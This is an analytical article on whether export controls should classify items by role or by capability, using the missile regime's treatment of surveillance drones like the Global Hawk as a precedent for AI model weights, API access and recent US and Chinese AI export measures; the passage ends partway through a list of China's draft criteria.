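# Classifying AI models by role or by capability for export control, and the precedent of unarmed drones

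## Export controls, AI models and two ways of sorting them

Export controls are laws that require companies to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Governments use them mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from rival states and armed groups. Any such law has to define which items need permission. It can sort them by role, meaning the job someone builds, sells or uses an item for, or by capability, meaning what the item could do, whatever its stated job. The two methods give the same answer for a great many goods, but they can give opposite answers for large unarmed drones, and the same may be true of AI models.

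The RQ-4 Global Hawk is an unmanned American surveillance aircraft that carries cameras, radar and radio receivers. The U.S. Air Force's *RQ-4 Global Hawk*, a fact sheet with figures from October 2014, lists its armament as "None", its payload as 1,360 kg and its range as 12,300 nautical miles, or about 22,800 km. For export purposes, its payload and range matter more than its lack of weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime (the "missile regime") is a voluntary arrangement, now of 35 states, that has limited exports of missiles and unmanned aircraft since 1987. Its strictest class, Category I, covers any unmanned aircraft able to carry 500 kg for 300 km. The missile regime's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) lists "cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones" on a single line. Under its *Guidelines for Transfer*, member governments should refuse to export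 Category I items except on rare occasions, "regardless of their purpose".

The reasoning is that the regime exists to keep states from acquiring ways to deliver nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and an aircraft that can lift more than a tonne of sensors could lift the same weight of weapons. When South Korea asked to buy the Global Hawk, Trimble reported in *Missile technology restrictions limit exports of UAV* that Lt Gen Jeffrey Kohler, then head of the Pentagon agency that handles arms sales, thought a sale was unlikely because of the regime. Kohler also thought it might be time to distinguish better between systems that could deliver such weapons and systems designed purely for reconnaissance, though he saw "some fine lines there".

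AI models raise a similar question. A company may sell a customer-service assistant built on a model that can also write attack software. Should export rules classify the product by its role as an assistant or by what the underlying model can do? Diplomats wrote the missile regime for rockets and aircraft, so its lessons apply to software only by analogy, and the analogy could fail at several points. Identifying those points requires some terms from both fields.

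### How an export control works

Most export controls begin with a list. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes the American version. The State Department licenses munitions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and keeps a Commerce Control List of them. Each entry on the list has a classification number, a description and a reason for control. The description often includes technical parameters, such as a minimum range or accuracy, and the entry covers only products that meet them. An exporter whose product fits an entry checks whether the destination requires a licence and, if so, applies for one. Other departments may review the application and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. An individual faces up to 20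 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for a criminal violation.

Whether a listed item gets a licence also depends on the government's starting position towards that kind of application. An exporter can expect approval under a presumption of approval unless something is wrong, and refusal under a presumption of denial unless the case is exceptional. Case-by-case review lies between them. The missile regime applies a *strong* presumption of denial to Category I and case-by-case review to Category II, its less strict class. A government can change its starting position without changing the list. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the United States moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for exporters who meet security, testing and production criteria.

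A good deal also hangs on small phrases in a list entry. The MTCR Annex defines several of them, and they run from a test of role to a test of capability:

- "Specially designed" is the narrowest. A piece of equipment is specially designed for a missile only if it has no other function or use.
- "Designed or modified" is looser. The equipment must have properties that make it fit for a particular application, but it may have other uses too. The Annex gives the example of a titanium-coated pump that someone designed for a missile, and which can also move corrosive fluids other than propellants.
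- "Capable of", like "usable in", asks only whether the item is suitable. Nobody need have configured or intended it for the purpose. Any memory circuit built to military specification is "capable of" working in a guidance system, on this definition, whether or not its maker ever thought about missiles.

The line that covers the Global Hawk uses "capable of". Other control systems use the same phrases, but states interpret them differently. In a 2026 backgrounder for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Kolja Brockmann notes that some states interpret "specially designed or modified" more strictly than others, and that both exporters and officials can find the test hard to apply to software.

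A list can only name what its drafters thought of, so governments add end-use controls, which require a licence because of what the buyer will do with an item, whatever its technical features. Lawyers call an end-use control that covers unlisted items a catch-all. In the United States, unlisted products are mostly low-technology consumer goods. They often need no licence, according to BIS's *Commerce Control List* page, but may need one if they are going to an embargoed country, a buyer of concern or a prohibited use. The European Union's catch-all, as EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* summarises it, applies to unlisted dual-use items intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Under the missile regime's catch-all, members must require authorisation for an unlisted item once they have told the exporter that it may be meant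 for a delivery system, and an exporter who already knows this must notify the authorities.

Export control law therefore already contains both ways of sorting. Parameters on a control list are used to classify an item by its measurable properties, while catch-all controls depend on what the buyer plans to do with it. Catch-all controls work only as well as the government's or the exporter's information about those plans.

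In US export control law, "export" covers more than physical shipment. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, it includes sending an item out of the country "in any manner", including electronically. It also includes releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The rule treats this release, known as a "deemed export", as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A company that shows controlled blueprints to a foreign engineer in its California office may therefore need a licence. Fergusson and colleagues report that BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed export licence applications in 2019, about 4% of all applications it received, and that about 44% of them concerned Chinese nationals.

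### What there is to export in an AI model

SIPRI describes roughly four stages in building an AI model. Developers decide what goals the model should fulfil, gather and prepare data, choose a machine-learning method, and then train the model. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. The weights hold what the model has learned. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay of June 2026, points out that the weights and the model's architecture (the fixed plan for how the numbers combine) together are the entire working model. Anyone who obtains the weights and has suitable computers can run the model and train it further to behave differently.

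Export law has no traditional category for AI models. A model might count as software or as "technology", which in this field means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. Controls on technology usually apply only where the information is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. A model trained to steer a particular missile could meet that test. According to SIPRI, the basic algorithms of machine learning mostly would not, because they have too many other uses. General-purpose models, such as large language models, are harder to classify. They can perform a wide range of tasks without having been built for any one of them. Governments worry most about frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

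Regulators who want a numerical threshold have tended to use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a law firm's summary of a January 2025 American rule that the government has since rescinded, gives the rule's threshold as 10^26 operations. A machine performing 10^15 operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to do that much arithmetic, and ten thousand such machines would need a little under four months. The count included later training, such as "fine-tuning" a finished model for a narrower job, but excluded collecting and curating data.

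Unlike range and payload, which describe what an aircraft can do, training compute measures how much computation went into making a model. It indicates the model's abilities only to the extent that more computation reliably produces more ability.

A customer abroad can either receive a model's weights, which the provider cannot later take back, or use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's software send requests over the internet and get answers back. With an API, the model stays on the provider's computers, and the customer never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The provider can keep records and refuse requests. It can also end the service, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it withdrew two of its models from every user after a Commerce Department order about foreign nationals.

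Customers with API access can still copy some of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This technique is called distillation. American law is unsettled on whether API access is an "export". According to Harvard Law Review, BIS has classed ordinary cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, making them open-weight models. Export rules generally exempt published material. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the version current in April 2026, places published information and software outside the regulations. The missile regime makes a similar exception for software and technology "in the public domain". No such exception could apply to a finished drone, because a physical aircraft cannot be published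 for download.

A model can usually do more than its provider allows, and safeguards are the measures that enforce those limits. Some are trained into the model, which learns to decline certain requests. Others are filters that check questions and answers, or routing that sends risky questions to a weaker model. When a model is exported, a customer who receives only the weights gets the trained refusals but not the filters or routing, because those are separate programs on the provider's machines.

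### Four things "role" can mean

Capability is fairly easy to state for both drones and AI models, though it can be hard to measure. The Global Hawk can carry 1,360 kg across an ocean. The capability of a frontier model behind an airline's help desk is everything it could do without its help-desk instructions and safeguards, which might include finding flaws in other companies' software.

Role is less simple than it first looks. The Global Hawk does surveillance and the help-desk model answers questions about lost luggage, but people who call such a system harmless in its role may mean any of four things. A rule that fits one of those meanings may not fit the others.

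They may mean the *designer's purpose*. The "R" in RQ-4 is the Pentagon's letter for reconnaissance, which was the aircraft's purpose before any particular customer bought one. There is often comparable evidence for a specialised AI model. SIPRI observes that preparing and labelling training data builds some intention into the data, and that many arms producers make or commission their own data sets, which makes the finished model's purpose easier to establish. There is much less evidence of this kind for a general-purpose model, because its designers wanted it to be useful for almost anything.

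They may instead mean the *equipment fitted*, which can change long after the design is finished. The Predator, a smaller American drone, entered Air Force service as the RQ-1. In 2002 the Air Force added Hellfire missiles and renamed it the MQ-1, with "M" for multi-role, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-1B Predator* fact sheet. It was still used mainly to collect intelligence. New equipment can also serve a peaceful purpose. The Air Force turned three Global Hawks into communication relays and gave them a new letter too. The closest equivalent in AI is probably whatever a developer or customer connects to the model. Giving a model access to an airline's booking records equips it for a different job than giving it a command line and a network scanner.

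A third meaning is the *stated use*, which is what the buyer says it will do. Export law gives such statements weight. A government in the missile regime must obtain assurances from the recipient state before it approves the export of a listed item that could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction. The recipient must promise to use the item only for the stated purpose and not to modify or copy it without consent. An AI customer makes a weaker promise when it accepts a provider's terms of service.

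The *actual use* is what the buyer in fact does with the product after the sale. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes how the State and Commerce Departments monitor whether buyers use exported drones appropriately. An AI provider can similarly monitor use through its record of API requests, but it has no such record when customers run the weights on their own machines.

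The four can differ for a single airframe. NASA's *Global Hawk High-Altitude Long-Endurance Aircraft*, last updated in July 2023, describes Global Hawks designed for military reconnaissance that the agency acquired from the Air Force. NASA fitted them with atmospheric probes and other scientific instruments and flew them between 2010 and 2017 to study hurricanes and the upper atmosphere. The fleet then helped the Defense Department develop sensors for test ranges. NASA lists a payload of more than 1,500 pounds (680 kg) and a maximum range of more than 11,000 nautical miles, so the aircraft's capability still lay well inside Category I.

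## How the missile regime sorts unmanned aircraft

The threshold that puts NASA's hurricane-research aircraft in the same class as a cruise missile comes from talks about nuclear missiles. France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States began those talks in 1983, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a reference page that the Nuclear Threat Initiative maintained until April 2026. Canada and Japan joined later. In 1985 the governments reached an interim agreement to control "nuclear-capable" ballistic and cruise missiles, which they defined as those that can deliver at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km. The seven governments announced the regime on 16 April 1987.

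The two numbers are usually explained as the payload and range needed to deliver a nuclear weapon. On this account, a country's first nuclear warhead would probably be crude and weigh about 500 kg, and a missile would need to fly only about 300 km to reach a rival in a compact region.

In the early 1990s the regime's members extended its aim from nuclear weapons to chemical and biological ones. A 500 kg floor suits those weapons badly, since a dangerous quantity of a biological agent can weigh far less. The regime's list now also covers any rocket or unmanned aircraft with a range of 300 km, whatever it can carry, and puts those with payloads under 500 kg in Category II. The rule for Category I has hardly changed since the early 1990s. A January 1993 version of the Guidelines, in a document from the Aerospace Corporation (2021), has the sentence about restraint "regardless of their purpose"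 in the same words as today's version.

According to the MTCR (2017) handbook, the members do not make licensing decisions as a group. Each applies the common rules under its own law and at its own discretion, and any decision of the regime itself needs consensus. NTI adds that the regime has no formal way to enforce the rules, though the United States backs them with a sanctions law. Consensus among 35 governments is hard to get. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls 2025* attributes the lack of a plenary meeting that year to a debate over who should chair the regime, and the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, reports that the regime issued no public statements in 2025. That difficulty probably helps to explain why a threshold from 1985 still governs aircraft designed much later.

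### The list, entry by entry

The Annex of 14 March 2024 appears to be the current edition, since NTI's chronology lists no later one. It changed only one entry, on a type of steel. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that the four main export control regimes, taken together, made "incremental updates" to their lists in 2025, so a small later amendment is possible.

An official who receives an application to export a complete aircraft can work through the MTCR Annex and Guidelines in this order:

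1. Does the aircraft carry a pilot? The regime covers delivery systems "other than manned aircraft", so a crewed aircraft falls outside it, whatever it can carry.
2. If the aircraft is unmanned, can it carry 500 kg or more over a distance of 300 km or more? If so, it belongs in Category I, under Item 1.A.2.
3. If it cannot, does it have a range of at least 300 km with any payload at all? If so, it belongs in Category II, under Item 19.A.2.
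4. If it has a shorter range, can it navigate by itself, or fly under an operator's control beyond the operator's sight? And does it have a sprayer that holds more than 20 litres, or has someone designed or modified it to take one? An aircraft that meets both conditions belongs in Category II, under Item 19.A.3.
5. Any other unmanned aircraft is off the list as a complete system. Some of its parts may still be on it, and the catch-all control for unlisted items still applies.

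The wording of Item 1.A.2 makes it hard to argue that a drone is exempt because of its role. Cruise missiles, target drones (which gunners practise on) and reconnaissance drones follow the word "including", so they are examples, and the entry also covers a cargo or weather drone of the same size. Item 1.A.1, the entry for rockets, has the same form and lists ballistic missiles alongside space launch vehicles and sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments. According to the MTCR website, launch vehicles call for caution because their technology is "virtually identical" to a ballistic missile's. The website has no equally plain statement about reconnaissance drones, but the matching form of the two entries suggests that the drafters reasoned about them in the same way. The Guidelines promise not to impede national space programmes, but only where those programmes "could not contribute"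 to delivering weapons of mass destruction, and a peaceful aim is not enough to meet that condition.

The spraying entry instead depends on the equipment fitted to the aircraft, or the equipment that the maker has prepared it to take, so one of the four senses of "role" does affect classification. The 20-litre threshold is about one jerrycan, and the Annex's own examples of aerosols are pesticides for crop dusting and dry chemicals for cloud seeding. A farm drone that never leaves its owner's fields can therefore be a Category II item, while a surveillance drone with a range of 250 km is not on the list. The concern is presumably that a crop sprayer could spread chemical or biological agents, a use of drones that some observers have warned about, according to the Congressional Research Service. The designer's purpose also matters in a small way, because the entry exempts model aircraft specially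 designed for recreation or competition.

The exclusion of manned aircraft is harder to reconcile with the regime's purpose. A crewed bomber can deliver a nuclear weapon at least as well as a Global Hawk could, and the Guidelines contain no explanation of why it is excluded. The Annex lists software for converting manned aircraft and operating them unmanned, and a converted aircraft that meets the threshold is a Category I system. Conversion can therefore move an airframe from outside the regime into its strictest class without changing its payload or range. The regime sorts by capability only among systems that fly without a crew, and whether a system has a crew is only loosely related to how dangerous it is.

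### Parts, where purpose counts for more

Category I also includes, under Item 2, the major subsystems usable in such rockets and aircraft, such as rocket stages, re-entry vehicles, guidance sets and the mechanisms that arm and fire a warhead. Guidance sets are covered if their error is no more than 3.33% of the range. At that limit, half the payloads sent 300 km would land within 10 km of the target. This would be poor accuracy for ordinary explosives, which is another sign that the drafters had weapons of mass destruction in mind.

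Under the Guidelines, a system that contains a Category I part is also Category I, unless the part cannot be separated, removed or duplicated. A drone too small to meet the main threshold might therefore still fall into Category I, the strictest class, because of its guidance set.

For several of these parts, though, the designer's purpose can lower the classification. A guidance set designed for manned aircraft, or a re-entry vehicle designed for something other than a weapon, may count as Category II if the sale comes with a statement of end use and the quantity fits that use. A note on small rocket engines for satellites sets the same conditions. The entry on particle accelerators exempts equipment "specially designed for medical purposes".

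The drafters wrote several role exemptions, but none for a complete reconnaissance drone that meets the Category I threshold. The Annex does not explain why, but the most likely reason is practical. An official can compare an order for guidance sets with the number of aircraft the buyer owns, and a large surplus would be suspicious. The same check does not work for complete drones, because even one is a whole delivery system.

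### How the Annex measures range and payload

A complete aircraft's category depends almost entirely on two measurements, so the Annex's definitions of them matter a good deal. Both definitions describe the most an aircraft could do.

"Range" is the maximum distance the aircraft can travel in stable flight, measured along the ground. Under the technical notes, the aircraft starts with a full load of fuel, flies at its most economical speed and height, and meets no wind. Two of the notes matter a great deal for surveillance drones.

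First, the Annex defines range as a one-way distance, as if every unmanned aircraft were a missile that needed no fuel for a return journey. A surveillance drone normally comes home, so its useful reach is at most half its range, and less if it spends time circling over what it is watching. A drone that can watch a border 160 km from its base and then return has a range of at least 320 km under this definition. That exceeds the 300 km threshold, even though its operator may never send it that far from base.

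The second is that officials must determine range "independently of any external factors", and the note gives operational restrictions, telemetry and data links as examples. A drone with fuel for 1,000 km has a range of 1,000 km even if it loses its radio link after 200 km, or if the buyer's operating manual requires it to stay within 100 km of base. This is presumably because a buyer could fit a better radio or ignore the manual. If officials applied the same principle to AI models, they would test a model with its filters and trained refusals removed, because a buyer who held the weights could remove them.

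"Payload" is the total mass that the aircraft can carry or deliver "that is not used to maintain flight". Engines, wings and fuel do not count. For unmanned aircraft other than cruise missiles, the following do:

- munitions, the mechanisms that arm and fire them, and the removable structures that hold and release them;
- countermeasures such as decoys and jammers, and equipment that alters how the aircraft appears to radar and other sensors, if removable;
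- equipment for the mission, such as devices that gather, record or transmit data, with any removable supporting structures;
- recovery equipment such as parachutes, if removable.

The third line covers a surveillance drone's cameras and radar, whose weight counts toward payload just as a bomb's would. The repeated condition about removal is, in full, that the equipment can come off without damage to the vehicle's structural integrity. This suggests that the rule counts such equipment because it could be replaced with a weapon of the same weight.

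The list for cruise missiles is shorter and omits data-gathering equipment and parachutes. An exporter might therefore need to know whether an aircraft is a cruise missile or another kind of unmanned aircraft, but the Annex does not define "cruise missile". The United States included a definition in a 2018 proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service. The missing definition seldom matters for a large surveillance drone, which exceeds the threshold on either list.

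### Trading range against payload

An aircraft's range depends on its payload, because its owner can divide the total weight it can lift between fuel and everything else. A manufacturer could exploit this by selling a drone with light sensors and large fuel tanks and advertising a payload of 400 kg. The Annex's introduction therefore requires governments to take account of "the ability to trade off 'range' and 'payload'" when they review an application. They have to consider what the aircraft could carry if its owner gave up range that a weapon would not need.

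The Annex contains no formula for this, but the arithmetic is simple if one assumes that the aircraft burns fuel at a steady rate. Let *W* be the mass that the aircraft can divide between fuel and payload, in kilograms, and let *b* be the fuel that it burns per kilometre. A flight of 300 km uses 300*b* of fuel, so the most that it could carry over that distance is

*W* − 300*b*

and the aircraft belongs in Category I if the result is 500 kg or more.

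A hypothetical drone can carry 900 kg of fuel and payload combined, and burns 0.1 kg of fuel per km. It belongs in Category I, because a 300 km flight would need only 30 kg of fuel, leaving 870 kg for payload. On the brochure's figures it looks like a Category II aircraft, because the maker sells it with 400 kg of sensors, which is below the 500 kg payload threshold. That leaves 500 kg for fuel, enough for 5,000 km.

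The table compares it with the same aircraft in a lighter configuration and with a slightly smaller design that burns fuel at the same rate.

| Invented drone | Mass to divide between fuel and payload | As sold | Most it could carry for 300 km | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, full sensors | 900 kg | 400 kg of sensors, 5,000 km | 870 kg | I |
| Large, light sensors | 900 kg | 100 kg of sensors, 8,000 km | 870 kg | I |
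| Smaller | 520 kg | 200 kg of sensors, 3,200 km | 490 kg | II |

Removing three-quarters of the large drone's sensors does not change its category. The maker sells the smaller drone with twice the sensor load of the lightly fitted large one, yet the smaller drone falls 10 kg below the threshold for the strict class. An exporter who could slightly reduce a design near that threshold to get below it would have a strong reason to do so.

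A heavily loaded aircraft burns more fuel per kilometre, so the figure of 870 kg is somewhat too high. Even doubling the fuel burn, however, would leave 840 kg, well above the 500 kg needed for Category I. The airframe is a more serious limit. Fuel usually sits in tanks in the wings or body, and an owner who leaves a tank half empty cannot always carry the same weight somewhere else. If the large drone's structure could bear no more than 450 kg of payload, the spare lift would be useless and the aircraft would belong in Category II. How much an owner could strengthen the structure, and whether that should count, are matters of engineering judgement. Each member applies the rules at its own discretion, so two governments could classify the same aircraft differently.

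### Classifying the Global Hawk

The Global Hawk falls well within Category I. The Air Force lists its payload as 1,360 kg, which is 2.7 times the payload threshold, and its range as about 22,800 km, which is 76 times the range threshold. The aircraft may not be able to reach both figures on the same flight, because heavy loads shorten range. But even if a full payload cut the range by nine-tenths, it would still carry 1,360 kg for more than 2,000 km.

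The aircraft's lack of weapons does not affect its classification, and a seller seems to have few ways to change the result. Removing the cameras and radar would not help, because payload is what the aircraft can carry, whether or not anything is on board. Software that kept the aircraft close to its base would probably count as an operational restriction, which officials must ignore. To make a Category II version, a manufacturer would have to cut the payload capacity by almost two-thirds in a way the buyer could not reverse, which would make the aircraft much less useful for surveillance. The classification of an aircraft this size is therefore very hard to evade through disguise, and just as hard to change with honest evidence that the aircraft is only for surveillance.

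### What follows from each category

The MTCR Guidelines treat the two categories differently. The rule closest to a ban is that governments will not authorise the export of production facilities for Category I items "until further notice". A production line would let a buyer make many drones without asking anyone's permission, which a single finished drone would not. Design and production technology for any item on the Annex must get as much scrutiny as the item itself, so far as national law permits.

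Exports of complete Category I aircraft face a strong presumption of denial, and the rare exceptions carry two conditions. The recipient government must give binding undertakings to the exporting government, so an undertaking from a private buyer is not enough. The exporting government must also take responsibility for all the steps needed to ensure that the aircraft is used only for its stated purpose.

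The presumption of denial has in practice left room for sales to close allies. The Congressional Research Service lists France, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom, all members of the regime, as buyers of American Category I drones. The presumption also leaves room for interpretation, because the Guidelines reserve the final decision to each government's "sole and sovereign judgement". The United States, for example, relaxed its own practice for drones in 2020 and 2025, although the Annex's threshold did not change.

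Members review Category II aircraft without that presumption against them. They still agree to exercise restraint but have "greater flexibility", according to the MTCR website, and NTI mentions end-use certificates or checks "where appropriate". The Guidelines require case-by-case review for everything on the Annex, including Category I, so the two categories differ in how strong a case the applicant has to make.

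Under a third rule, the strong presumption of denial also applies when a government judges, on all the persuasive information it has, that a buyer intends to use an item to deliver weapons of mass destruction. This rule covers everything on the Annex and all missiles, whether listed there or not. A farm drone with a 25-litre tank would normally be a routine Category II case. If intelligence showed that the buyer was a chemical weapons programme, the drone would face the same strong presumption of denial as a Global Hawk.

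Purpose can therefore raise the barrier for a small drone, but governments must apply the strong presumption to a large one however peaceful the plan. A good purpose can only help to make the case for an exception. The drafters seem to have trusted evidence of bad intentions more than evidence of good ones. That is reasonable if buyers with bad intentions tend to hide them, and if an aircraft may outlast the government that made promises about its use.

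### Where role comes back in

Once an official has settled the category, governments must weigh six factors that the Guidelines list for any application to export an Annex item: general concern about the spread of weapons of mass destruction; the capabilities and aims of the recipient state's missile and space programmes; how much the export could matter to the development of a delivery system; the end use; the international agreements that apply; and the risk that terrorists could obtain the item. The export's importance to a delivery system depends a good deal on the item's technical features, while most of the other factors concern the buyer, its plans and its surroundings.

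Suppose two states each ask to buy the same large reconnaissance drone, saying they want to patrol their coasts. One has no missile programme, while the other is developing ballistic missiles and has refused to explain them. Both applications start from the same presumption because they concern the same Category I aircraft. After weighing the six factors, a government might well treat the first as one of its rare exceptions, particularly if the buyer is an ally with a long coast and few patrol aircraft, but it would almost certainly refuse the second.

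The stated use also becomes a condition of sale, because the recipient government must promise to keep to it and not to modify, copy or pass on the item without consent. The promise not to pass the item on also covers "replicas" and "derivatives", so a state that bought a surveillance drone and built its own version from what it had learned could not freely sell that version to a third country.

These promises cover most of what the classification leaves out. Fitting bombs to a reconnaissance drone does not change its category, because sensors and bombs both count towards payload, but it would break the promise not to modify the aircraft without consent. The regime therefore treats a change of role as a breach of a promise between governments, and the exporting government can act only after it discovers the breach.

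## Export rules written for AI models since 2025

Under the missile regime, an official classifies a drone by its range and payload, then considers its purpose when deciding on the licence. Governments that wanted to control AI models had no agreed measurements of that kind. Since January 2025 the United States has tried three approaches and China has drafted a fourth.

| Measure | What it controls | What triggers the control | Does role matter? | Status in early December 2026 |
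|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Weights of the most advanced closed models, and advanced chips | For weights, training compute of at least 10^26 operations | Not for classification | Rescinded, never enforced |
| US order to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Access to two named models | The user's nationality | No | Withdrawn |
| China's Announcement No. 48, 16 October 2026 | Transfer abroad of large-model and agent technology | Size, ranking, training data or measured performance | Yes, for a ban on some agents | Draft, with a registration duty in force |
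| US rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | Advanced chips in data centres | The customer's headquarters and the volume of computing | Only through one exemption | In force |

### Closed weights and entry 4E091

The American rule of January 2025 came closest to an entry on the missile regime's control list. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to any buyer in any country, unless an exception applied.

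BIS chose to control the weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, and a rival can reverse-engineer these more easily than train new weights. A thief can also copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. BIS therefore wanted some control even over exports to allies, because it saw a risk of theft or diversion even when a vetted company there held the weights.

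Under an exception, companies in 18 foreign destinations, including Japan, Germany and South Korea, would not have needed a licence, as long as neither the company nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the listed group. For other buyers, BIS planned to weigh the sensitivity of the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient had agreed to.

The buyer's intended use is not one of those three factors. A hospital group and a car maker in the same country would have needed the same licence for the same weights, and better security would have helped either applicant more than a more beneficial use. BIS expected advanced models to bring wide benefits in fields such as healthcare and climate modelling, but it linked those benefits to vetted recipients working under secure conditions. Its older bans on particular end uses, such as weapons of mass destruction,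 would still have applied.

The rule had two exemptions based on what was already available. Open-weight models needed no licence, in line with the general treatment of published material. Closed models weaker than the best open ones were also exempt, even if they had passed the compute threshold. Under the second exemption, whether a closed model needed a licence depended partly on what other developers had published. If a company had needed a licence to export a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and another developer had then published the weights of a better model, the requirement would have lapsed although the company's model had not changed. Under the missile regime, by contrast, a Category I drone stays in Category I however many better drones are on the market.

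BIS also put no new restrictions on foreign customers who used even the most advanced hosted models through apps and APIs. The rule covered where weights and large groups of chips were physically located. BIS expected hosting to give customers abroad the benefits of a model without anyone there holding a copy. The approach is loosely comparable to controlling the sale of a drone while letting its owner sell surveillance flights to anyone.

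The other half of the rule limited exports of advanced chips, and BIS tried to set a threshold that would rise over time. It measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A vetted data-centre company from outside the allied group could have installed up to 633 million TPP in any one country by early 2025, rising in steps to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep such companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the computing needed for the most advanced models. The eightfold rise over two years shows how quickly BIS expected a fixed number to go out of date, whereas the missile regime has kept its thresholds of 500 kg payload and 300 km range since it began in 1987.

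No company had to comply with entry 4E091. The rule took effect in January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes protests from industry and partner countries before that decision. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, leaving companies unsure which parts still applied. BIS formally removed most of it, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026. The entry is therefore evidence of how officials would write a capability threshold for models, but there is no record of how such a threshold works in practice.

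### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The next American control on models was a letter to one company, Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was disabling access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after the government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Anthropic said the order cited "national security authorities" and linked the order to reported ways of bypassing the models' safeguards. The company considered these weaknesses minor and common to other models.

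The order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States. Anthropic also withdrew the models from American users, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's citizenship. An airline's help desk, a university laboratory and a hacking group would all have lost access on the same day. The Commerce Department exempted a group of trusted partners on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June. A Shenzhen trade office's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin on trade measures for Chinese exporters, lists the withdrawal in its 6 July issue.

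The letter named two models and published no threshold. It was therefore quick to issue, and developers could not avoid it by building a model just below a limit. But a rival with an equally capable model could not tell whether that model would be named next, and Anthropic had no published figure to design towards. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected the reason was the company's dispute with the Department of War, which had designated it a supply chain risk in February. A published numerical threshold would have made that suspicion easier to test, because anyone could have checked which other models exceeded it.

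One of the two parts of the legal argument over the order concerns the government's power to demand a licence for something that is on no control list. According to Just Security, the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for any activity the department finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department does this through what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular Chinese buyers. Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreign person in the world.

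An is-informed letter works much like a catch-all control, so its use here is odd. If the department relied on this power, it would have had to find that access by foreigners in general might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, whatever each of them was doing. A power meant for dangerous end uses would then have been used to control capability.

The other part of the argument is whether access to a hosted model is an export. The broad American definition of an export favours the government, but an API customer receives only answers, which suggests that access is not an export. BIS's own policy on cloud computing also supports that view, as does the Diffusion Rule, which distinguished between exporting weights and giving access through an API. An answer may itself contain controlled technology, such as working instructions for part of a missile, but then the export would seem to be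 the answer, and a control on such answers would not obviously justify cutting off the whole model.

The government might not have needed to win that second argument. The power that Just Security describes covers "any activity" of the relevant kind, so the department could perhaps have required a licence to provide the service without showing that anything had been exported. The difficulty would then again have been the breadth of the finding about weapons.

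Entry 4E091 was still formally in the regulations that June, but it would not have helped the government because it controlled weights and the order was about access. The order also treated safeguards differently from a drone's operating restrictions, which officials must ignore. Anthropic says the government acted because of reports that users could get round the safeguards, which suggests that officials had been willing to rely on them until then.

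### China's draft catalogue

Of these four measures, China's Announcement No. 48 has the most detailed technical criteria for models and agents. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published it on 16 October 2026, proposing additions to China's catalogue of controlled technologies. Exporters may not send "prohibited" technologies abroad and need a licence for "restricted" ones. The draft would add 40 technologies, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted. Of the 40, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

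Rong Zhihui (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, sets out the numerical criteria. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up its weights;
- its ability ranks among the top ten in the world.

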